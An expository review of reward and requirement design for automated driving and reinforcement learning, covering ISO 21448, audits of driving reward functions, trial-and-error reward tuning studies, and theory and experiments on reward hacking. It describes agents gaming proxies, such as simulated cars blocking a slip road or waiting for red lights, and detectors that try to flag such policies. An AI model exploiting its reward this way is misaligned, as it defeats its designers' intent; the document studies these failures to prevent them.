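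People do better with narrower questions. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic managed to write and read simple temporal-logic queries about what a driving agent did, although some ignored the constraints or confused "behind" with "in front of". A safety check has to rule out every bad behaviour, which is much harder than recognising one that has been described.

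Experts also make mistakes in formal requirements. In the overview by Tumova and colleagues, a sample task tells a robot to avoid an epoxy floor. The printed formula requires the robot to be "not always" on the epoxy, when the task needs "always not". The formula therefore allows the robot to cross the floor on every round as long as it gets off at some point. The mistake is harmless in a textbook example, but a planner given that formula would follow it, and a proof would confirm that the plan complied.

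Software can help to catch such slips. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used a program called STL Debugger, which shows users examples of what a formula means so that they can compare them with what they intended and revise the formula. The researchers found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people behaviour that only barely satisfies a requirement, which robustness makes easy to find. That seems more promising than asking people to imagine the bad cases, because falsification tools are already good at finding them. Language models can also draft formulas from plain English, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that they make errors and need accurate human supervision, which the participants at Lincoln Laboratory found difficult.

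### Requirements that nobody wrote

A system can meet a correctly written requirement and still fail because another requirement is missing. Ames and colleagues recall an old distinction between safety, which means that bad things don't happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. A robot that never moves satisfies every requirement to keep its distance. The A320 landing at Warsaw is a more serious example. Airbus wanted the spoilers never to open in the air, and its logic met that requirement throughout the landing, so a proof that it did would have succeeded. A second requirement, that the spoilers open within two seconds of the first wheel touching the runway, would have exposed the fault. Falsification would probably have quickly found a one-wheeled landing that violated this second requirement, but only after someone had written it down.

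Separate requirements are still worth having, because a fault in the reward then causes harm only if the requirements miss it too. They help less when the same engineers write both, because engineers who forgot about lava when they wrote the reward will probably forget it again when they write the requirements.

The car industry addresses this problem in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with hazards in cars whose electronics work as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as broken hardware and software bugs, and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and names two kinds of shortcoming, which roughly match the two sides of the perfect-sensing test. A "performance insufficiency" is a technical limit, as when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car. An "insufficiency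 of specification" is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. ISO's example is a cruise control whose incomplete specification of following distance lets the car get too close to the one in front.

Circumstances that expose such a shortcoming are known in the standard as "triggering conditions", and much of the work it specifies consists of looking for them through analysis, simulation and long road tests. The standard doesn't specify the right following distance. Its bibliography includes the handbook for Leveson's STPA. The first edition, from June 2022, is still current in December 2026, but ISO has marked it for revision, and ISO's committee began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026.

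ISO accepts that a specification may have unknown insufficiencies when a car goes on sale. The 2022 edition therefore has separate chapters on known and unknown hazardous scenarios, as well as a chapter on monitoring cars in use, which the 2019 edition lacked. Monitoring is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on someone anticipating the hazard, but it can reveal a missing requirement only after a car on the road has encountered a situation the requirement should have covered.

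## Audits of reward functions for automated driving, 2021–2023

Carmakers following ISO 21448 look for faults in their specifications, but researchers who trained driving policies by reinforcement learning had no comparable routine for checking their rewards. They typically trained a policy, watched it drive and changed the reward if they disliked the result. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight "sanity checks" for judging a reward separately from the algorithm that learns from it, and applied them to published research.

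Their sample of 19 publications included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from venues that specialise in automated driving. They studied ten of the 19 in detail. Only one of the ten fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they had to write to authors for missing information. All of these reward functions were used in research, so the results don't explain crashes of driverless cars on public roads.

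| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | People and the reward rank two drives differently | 7 of 9 scored a crash above parking |
| 3. Indifference point | Driving outscores parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 were too lenient |
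| 4. Learnable loopholes | An unwanted habit raises the score | No disastrous cases |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters, such as comfort, has no effect on the score | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, such as damage to the car | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until training went well | All 8 teams that described their process |
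| 8. Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the learning problem | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault. Failing one of the other four is only a warning.

### Rewards for how to drive

The check for unsafe shaping starts from the standard textbook rule that a reward should measure what the designers want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should behave. A reward for staying near the centre of the lane breaks this rule because staying there is usually good driving but isn't the purpose of a trip. When Knox and colleagues find such a term, they ask whether its designers used a method with a guarantee, such as a potential-based bonus, or gave a persuasive argument that the term is safe.

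They found 13 clear cases of shaping and two arguable ones. Some of these classifications are a matter of judgement, since nobody has written down the true objective of driving. The clear cases included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes. Such a penalty would lower the score of a car that moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

The researchers studied ten papers in detail, including eight of the 13. None of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Only one described a harmful effect. In that paper, Jaritz and colleagues reported that their car in a racing game failed to take the best line partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged.

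A penalty for a real cost, such as fuel, can also conflict with safety, for example by discouraging a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues distinguish this from shaping because a trade between two outcomes that people care about can make the whole trip better. A car that gives up safety to stay in the centre of its lane, by contrast, gains nothing that people want. If the designers weight fuel correctly, the penalty will rarely affect the number of crashes, since avoiding a crash is worth far more than the fuel saved.

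### A crash or a parked car

People can often say which of two drives is better, though few could say how many points each deserves. A reward function that ranks the two the other way round is flawed, severely so if people strongly prefer one of the drives. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher than parking. They didn't calculate these totals for the other nine publications, but after looking at those reward functions they expected a similar proportion to fail.

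A reward function can rank a trip that ends in a crash at the halfway point above staying parked if the car earns more in the first half of the trip than it loses in the crash. Penalties for standing still can have the same effect. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car blocked by a stationary obstacle. With invented penalties of 0.1 points per second for waiting and 20 points for a crash, the car would lose fewer points by driving into the obstacle than by waiting more than 200 seconds.

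### How many kilometres per crash

A reward function can score a crash below staying parked and still score a car that crashes far too often above one that never drives. The third check is therefore to calculate how often a car could crash before its average score fell to that of the parked car.

Suppose that a reward pays 1 point per kilometre and deducts 20 for a crash. A successful 10 km trip scores 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 20 = −15, and parking scores 0. If a fraction *p* of trips succeeds, driving and parking score the same when

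$$10p - 15(1-p) = 0, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.6.$$

Out of every ten trips, six then succeed and cover 60 km in total, and four crash after 5 km each, for another 20 km. That is four crashes in 80 km, or one per 20 km.

This distance is numerically equal to the penalty because the car earns 1 point per kilometre. Its total score is the number of kilometres driven minus the penalty times the number of crashes. For a trip of any length, the score is zero when the number of kilometres per crash equals the number of points in the penalty.

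| Crash penalty | Score for a crash halfway | Success rate at which driving equals parking | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | None, as driving always scores higher | 3 km |
| 20 | −15 | 60% | 20 km |
| 1,000 | −995 | 99.0% | 1,000 km |
| 1,000,000 | −999,995 | 99.999% | 1 million km |

A designer who will tolerate only one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of a million points.

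Knox and colleagues compared each reward's break-even distance with estimates of how far American drivers travel between crashes. The United States lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving, so the crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers give very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. They calculated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the sober rate by 37, the estimated effect of a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

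The comparison is crude. The human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, which makes people look safer than they are. Also, one of the nine rewards came from the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But under-reporting is very unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

A lenient reward doesn't mean the trained car will crash that often. In the example, a safe arrival scores more than either a crash or parking, so a car that can always arrive safely scores best by doing so. The size of the penalty matters when a safe arrival isn't certain. Suppose the car reaches a junction halfway through the 10 km trip, where it can either stop for good and keep its 5 points or force its way through the traffic. With a penalty of 20, forcing its way through scores better on average as long as the chance of a crash is below 20%. With a penalty of a million, the chance would have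 to be below about one in 200,000.

### Would a large penalty teach a car to stay parked?

One objection to a penalty of a million points per crash is that a car would never learn to drive. If it crashed on half its trips early in training, it would lose about 500,000 points per trip on average, while a parked car would lose nothing. The learning algorithm would settle on not moving, which is correct given how dangerous the current policy is, but the car would then never get the practice it needs to improve.

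Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use explicit and rigorous shaping. No fixed penalty is right for every stage of learning, they add, because a penalty that encourages a beginner to drive is too weak for an expert. They propose keeping the true reward fixed at a realistic level of risk but training with a temporarily smaller penalty, which would grow as the car improved until it reached its true value and the shaping ended. They leave it to later work to show that this succeeds in practice.

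Some later evidence supports the objection. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a car whose only reward was a penalty for collisions ended up barely moving. But the car got no reward for driving, so standing still was the best policy, and the result doesn't show how a large penalty would work alongside a reward for progress. Another reward in the same comparison, designed for smooth driving but with large safety penalties, often made the car too cautious.

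In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept the collision penalty small so that a car early in training would not lose points by starting to drive. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and a collision deducts 1 point and ends the run. A car that crashes halfway without breaking any other rules therefore scores 49, while a parked car scores 0, so the reward fails the second check.

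Ending the run gives the car another reason to avoid crashes, because it forfeits the rest of the route. In simulation, the trained policy had far fewer collisions than one trained with an older, more complicated reward, but it also had 30 times as much training data. The weakness would show in a situation like the blocked junction, where a car that stops for good halfway keeps 50 points. Trying to force its way through would score better on average unless the chance of a crash was above 98%. Knox and colleagues had proposed increasing the penalty during training, but Jaeger's team kept it at 1.

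### Putting a price on a crash

A designer has to decide how heavily to penalize a crash. Knox and colleagues tried to write parts of a better reward function and found even the simple-looking parts difficult. For example, a reward for progress could measure the share of the route that the car has covered. But this gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the others, though the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

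Combining the parts of a reward function is also hard, because travel time, legal penalties and injuries come in different units. The researchers suggest converting them all into money, so that a reward measures the expected net benefit to everyone a trip affects. Governments already do this for some safety decisions. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life, a figure for weighing small reductions in the risk of death against their cost.

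Pricing a death at $11.6 million in a reward function doesn't guarantee that a car will be safer than a human driver. If each kilometre of travel were worth a dollar after other costs, driving would score the same as staying parked at one death per 11.6 million kilometres. Mobileye's estimates imply about one fatal accident per 48 million kilometres for human drivers, so a car at that break-even point would be about four times as dangerous. A regulator who wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers would need to set that as a separate limit.

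### Loopholes in trained policies

The check for loopholes starts from an unwanted behavior in a trained policy, so it can find faults that a comparison of two imagined drives might miss. The designer calculates the score of a run that contains the behavior, then changes the run just enough to remove it and calculates the score again. If the original run scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole.

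Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had noticed them and tuned the rewards to remove them. Jaeger and colleagues later found one in Roach, a popular system for the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Roach rewards a car for matching a target speed. The target is zero at a red light, so a car stopped there earns the full speed reward with no risk of collision. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. Some cars learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one.

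Many of them eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still drove more slowly than usual towards green lights. In one run the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second, passed the light and then sped up again. Jaeger's team presumed that it had slowed to catch the next red light, though this milder behaviour could easily be mistaken for caution.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

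All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards described much the same process. They added up several weighted terms, trained a policy, and adjusted the terms or weights until the policy drove well enough. This process probably catches the worst loopholes. But a reward tuned with one algorithm, one simulator and short training runs may work badly under other conditions, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. Tuning the reward this way also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one used for tuning.

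Designers can still have good reason to change a reward after watching a policy, if watching it teaches them something about what they want. Knox and colleagues also see no problem with tuning a shaping reward by trial and error, as long as the designers define it separately from the true reward.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. In their survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then ran experiments in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It has to keep eating to avoid hunger, can't eat while thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function consists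 of four numbers, one for each possible state: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, or neither.

How the reward functions ranked against each other depended heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings. The study compared rankings of 5,196 reward functions across different settings of one algorithm, and of 107 reward functions across four algorithms. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12 across settings and between −0.08 and 0.25 across algorithms.

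With the same reward function, the DDQN algorithm earned a total true score of 232,055 over 5,000 training runs, while the A2C algorithm earned only 107. The researchers had chosen this pair because the gap was so large, so they repeated the test 30 times. The averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, a smaller but still substantial gap.

### Thirty people and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also gave the task to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, from four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

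Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier one by the same person did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With DDQN, one participant's earlier reward scored 138,092 and its replacement scored 1,031.

This figure probably overstates the participants' mistakes. Their bonus depended on how well their reward worked with the algorithm and settings they had chosen, so they had little reason to care about other algorithms. The figure does show how easily someone can tune a reward to one algorithm without noticing, which matters if other researchers later reuse that reward.

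More than half of the submitted rewards (53%) failed to describe the task, meaning that for at least one layout of the grid, even a perfect optimiser of the reward would not have behaved as the participant wanted. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners.

The researchers traced many of the failures to how participants chose the four numbers. 83% judged how good it was to be in each state, but only 30% mentioned how the reward would add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. Each number looks sensible by itself, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 points on most steps, while one that sets off for the food may have to walk back hungry and thirsty, losing a point at every step.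 The best policy for this reward was to drink forever. The circling bicycle shows the same mistake, since its designers rewarded each move towards the goal without adding up the rewards over a whole lap.

Shaping wasn't necessary, because all the available algorithms could learn from the true score, yet 97% of participants used it. The study covers only one artificial task with a short time limit, and many participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to professional engineers. On the other hand, the task was much simpler than driving, and everyone knew exactly what the true score was. The study isn't fully independent of the driving audit, as Knox, Allievi and Peter Stone worked on both.

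Jaeger and colleagues found separate evidence that a reward's success depends on training settings. They compared Roach's reward with their own simpler one at two mini-batch sizes (the number of samples the algorithm processes per update). The table gives CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
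|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 21 | 38 |

Tests at only the smaller size would have favored keeping Roach's reward, even though tests at the larger size would have led a team to reject it. How well a reward works can also depend on the simulator. For nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, Jaeger's team wrote another version of their reward that adds terms for comfort and safe distances instead of multiplying by them. This version raised their scores in nuPlan but gave worse results in CARLA. In nuPlan the car starts at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so it can't stay parked, as it can in CARLA.

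### Has practice improved?

Later reviews suggest that many of the same problems persist. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed added their terms together. Many gave the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, nine papers left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. They recommend rulebooks, nuTonomy's ranked lists of rules, as an alternative to weighted sums.

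"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports finding no framework for validating a driving reward other than its eight checks, which it describes as difficult to apply by hand. Nobody can list every situation in which a reward might encourage bad driving. The paper suggests automating the checks with tools that generate dangerous traffic situations, much as falsification tools look for inputs that break a requirement.

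*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered about 100 papers that used CARLA. Collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the centre of the lane were among the most common reward terms. One paper gave a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also earn. Neither review calculated whether crashing would score higher than staying parked, so the two reviews show that shaping is still common but not how many recent rewards would fail the second or third check.

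The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) increases with speed as well as distance, and includes a penalty for distance from the centre of the lane. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a car receives 1 point for reaching its goal, and the collision penalty is a random number between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the car's speed. Leaving aside the smaller terms, a car that crashes before reaching its goal has received no reward, so this reward function passes the second check. But the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is between 1 and 4 points, so driving has the same expected reward as staying parked at a success rate of only 50% to 80%.

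Researchers have also begun to automate parts of the process. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) quantifies the second check by comparing a person's ranking of different sets of drives with the reward's ranking. The result depends on how good the person's stated preferences are. Other researchers use language models for the trial and error, having them write a reward, examine the trained policy and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices for such systems on simulated robots, and only four clearly helped across different tasks and methods. Similarly, in the grid world, a reward's success with one learning method poorly predicted its success with another.

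## Experiments and theorems on optimising a wrong reward, 2022–2026

The driving audits examined reward functions on paper. They could show that a reward ranked crashing above staying parked, but not whether a more capable learner would do more damage under that reward than a less capable one. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by keeping a wrong reward unchanged and optimising it harder.

In these experiments, the agent trains on a proxy reward. The researchers also write a formula for the "true reward", which represents the intended objective, and use it only to grade the result. Few real tasks have an intended objective that anyone can write down and measure, so nearly all of this work uses simulators.

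### Nine wrong rewards

In 2022 Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling driverless cars in traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of increasing ability on each proxy.

| Task and intended objective | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
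|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, gentle acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic: balance health, economy and politics | Too small a penalty for illness | No | – |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
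| Riverraid: points and smooth movement | Smoothness counts for too little | No | – |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin: low cost to the patient | Medical risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

The experiments measured ability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which was increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy, but for five of the nine proxies they scored lower on the true reward.

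Network size is a rough measure of an agent's ability, so the researchers also tried three other measures. When they let the traffic agent choose its accelerations more finely, its proxy score hardly changed but its true reward fell. More random testing for infection gave the pandemic agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smoothness first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although using larger networks had not lowered it.

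The harm in these cases varies a good deal. The larger pandemic networks imposed restrictions early, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The problem with this policy was political, because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of illness. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after subtracting the savings from fewer emergency visits at $1,350 each. A patient who could afford the insulin might still prefer that policy.

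One of the harmless proxies rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points in the ordinary game. (Some agents did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.)

### The car that stopped on the ramp

The clearest case is a simulated motorway with a slip road. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of the driverless cars, using the position and speed of each one and of the cars immediately ahead and behind. The researchers wanted a short average commute, but the proxy they rewarded was a high average speed.

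Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks kept the driverless cars stopped on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room, and they greatly outnumbered the cars trying to join, so the average speed rose. The average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

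An invented example shows how the two averages can differ. Suppose 18 cars are on the motorway and two are on the slip road.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 18 motorway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the two ramp cars | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Average time per kilometre, if each ramp car takes an hour | 50 seconds | 396 seconds |

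A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its share of the average, but it can add to the average commute time without limit. An agent with perfect knowledge of the traffic would still have stopped the cars, so better sensors would not have helped.

Pan and colleagues call a sudden change of this kind a phase transition. One plausible reason for it is that stopping is a different plan from merging, not a more extreme version of it. A car that only hesitates slows itself down and may still hold up the motorway, so an agent gains little by moving gradually from one plan to the other. An engineer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging properly and had no reason to expect a larger network to block the ramp.

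Checking whether the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not have given a reliable warning. The researchers calculated the correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined, and it was negative only in the ramp case. In other cases it was clearly positive, but the true reward still fell as agents improved.

### Detecting the bad policies

An operator who can't observe the true reward might still notice that a new policy behaves oddly. Pan and colleagues tested this with a detector that used one trusted policy, from a small or medium-sized network, to pick out the bad policies from a group of between 10 and 23. The detector ran each unknown policy, compared its likely actions at regular intervals with those of the trusted policy in the same situation, and treated a large difference as suspicious.

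The table shows how often each of three detectors gave a bad policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. The detectors used two measures of difference, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger, and either averaged the differences over a run or took their range.

| Fault in the proxy | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
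| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured near the merge | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces commuting time | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Traffic at a bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Two of the three detectors did little better than guessing on the blocked ramp. The third did well on the pandemic task but poorly on another traffic task, and an operator would not know beforehand which one to trust. The percentages are also imprecise because the groups were small. The first 81%, for example, means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly. One of the researchers had labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

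Using a detector's output as part of the training objective would make the detector another proxy for the agent to optimise against.

### When a proxy is hackable

It would be better to write a proxy that no amount of optimisation could turn against its designers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

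$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where *J* is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that values all rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy still ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5 points) above cleaning the kitchen alone (3 points). Leaving out detail is sometimes safe, but that depends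 on true values the designer may not know.

Those comparisons assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms. A hypothetical delivery robot with three policies shows that randomness makes safety much harder to achieve. Its proxy reward counts deliveries but not blocked fire exits.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: deliver parcels safely | 10 | 10 |
| B: stay at the dock | 0 | 0 |
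| C: block a fire exit | 0 | −20 |
| Half A, half C | 5 | −5 |

The proxy is unhackable if the robot can choose only A, B or C. It gives B and C the same score, but never ranks two policies in the wrong order. If the robot can also toss a coin at the start of each run to choose between A and C, the proxy becomes hackable, because this mixture has a higher proxy score than staying at the dock but a lower true reward.

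The main theorem shows that a proxy reward is almost always hackable. If a robot can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, the proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

Expected reward is an average, so it changes linearly with the proportions in which a robot mixes two policies. The possible mixtures of policies A, B and C form a triangle with those policies at its corners. Within the triangle, policies with equal proxy scores lie along one set of parallel lines, and policies with equal true rewards lie along another. If the two sets run in different directions, they cross, and near any crossing the robot can move to a policy with a higher proxy score and a lower true reward.

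Considering only near-optimal policies does not solve the problem. A robot that follows A 99% of the time and C otherwise scores 9.9 on the proxy and 9.7 on the true reward. One that follows A 98.5% of the time and B otherwise scores 9.85 on both. The proxy still ranks them wrongly, though choosing the first robot now lowers the true reward by only 0.15 points.

The definition of an unhackable proxy is very strict. Skalse and colleagues accept that it may be too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the delivery example, a perfect optimiser would choose A under either reward and do no harm. The definition also counts behaviour that an agent is very unlikely to find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem rules out a useful simplified reward that is safe however an agent optimises it. Designers therefore have to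 restrict the policies or the optimisation. With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy can exist without giving every policy the same score or ranking them all exactly as the true reward does. A proxy that simplifies the true reward, by treating some unequal policies as equal and changing nothing else, exists only under further conditions.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

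*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why optimising a hackable proxy often improves the true objective at first but later worsens it.

An occupancy measure describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies is a point in a space with many dimensions. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, with policies that involve no randomness at its corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward until it meets a side, and then along the side.

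A two-dimensional example is enough to show the effect. A walker in a fenced field should go as far north as possible but has been told to go north-east. The proxy is kilometres north plus kilometres east. The northern fence starts 6 km north of the walker and slants gently south as it runs east. The eastern fence is 10 km away.

| Position | Km east | Km north (true reward) | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
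| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Northern fence | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Eastern corner | 10 | 1 | 11 |

At first the walker gains 1 km north for every kilometre east. At the fence, the only way to raise the proxy is to follow the fence east, which takes the walker back south. The proxy stays 45 degrees from the right direction throughout the walk, but the fence makes pursuing it harmful.

This accounts for several features of reward hacking. The true reward is less likely to fall when the angle between the two rewards is small, but the risk grows with more optimisation because each new side turns the path further from the proxy's original direction. Behaviour may also change abruptly, because the best policy for a reward sits at a corner of the shape, and a slight change in the reward's direction can move the best corner to the opposite side.

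To estimate how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small simulated tasks, including grids, trees and networks of randomly linked states. For each task they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3% of more than 30,000 cases, the true reward was lower at full optimisation than at some earlier point. They write in their introduction that such falls occur "with high probability", which seems strong for about one case in five. Engineers don't write rewards at random, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often the true reward would fall in a real project.

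### Stopping early

If the harm comes late, a designer could stop training before it begins. The difficulty is to choose the moment without seeing the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that needs only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Before each stage of training, it compares the gain in proxy reward with the distance that the policy would move. Training stops as soon as

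$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{size of the proxy}.$$

The size of the proxy is the fastest rate at which its score can rise, which for the walker is about 1.41 points per kilometre. The score rises at this rate on the first leg, but the leg along the fence gains only 3 points in 6.7 km, or 0.45 per kilometre. If the designer believes that the proxy differs from the true reward by at most 45 degrees, the threshold is 1 point per kilometre, and the walker stops at the fence with 4 km of northward progress.

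The rule guarantees that the true reward does not decrease during training, provided its direction is within the assumed limit. In the experiments, the rule prevented every such decrease. But a designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees would set the threshold at about 0.25, and the walker would continue to the eastern corner.

Stopping early can also lose reward when the limit is right. Suppose the designers had wanted the walker to go east. The instruction would still be 45 degrees off, so the rule would stop the walker 4 km east of the start, although following the fence would have taken it 10 km east. On average, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of simulated task. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

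Designers must set the limit on the angle, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour and comparing their judgements with the proxy. They must also estimate how often the policy visits each state, which is demanding and inexact for a large system. The rule is therefore most attractive where avoiding a fall in the true reward matters more than achieving the best performance.

### Rewards learned from data

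Many developers train a model to predict rewards from human judgements instead of writing a reward by hand. Karwowski and colleagues point out that such a model may be accurate on its training data and still lead to bad behaviour, because an agent that optimises it will encounter different situations from those in the data.

A reward model's low average error can hide a large error that an agent will exploit. Suppose a model predicts the reward for 10,000 recorded moments of driving, and in one of them a car has stopped on a slip road. If the model overrates that moment by 100 points and gets all the others right, its average error is only 0.01 points. But an agent that searches for high predicted rewards will find that moment, and if it then stays stopped on the slip road, the error is 100 points at every step. Testing the model on more recordings from the same drivers would probably not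 reveal the fault, since they almost never stop there.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The stopped car example also suggests a remedy. If a proxy is reliable in ordinary situations, an agent could optimise it while staying near them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this idea into a definition and a training method.

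The definition starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A formula counts as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. This requirement excludes formulas that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The proxy and the true reward may still differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The base policy's true reward is a sensible threshold for failure, because designers who end up below it would have done better to keep the policy they had.

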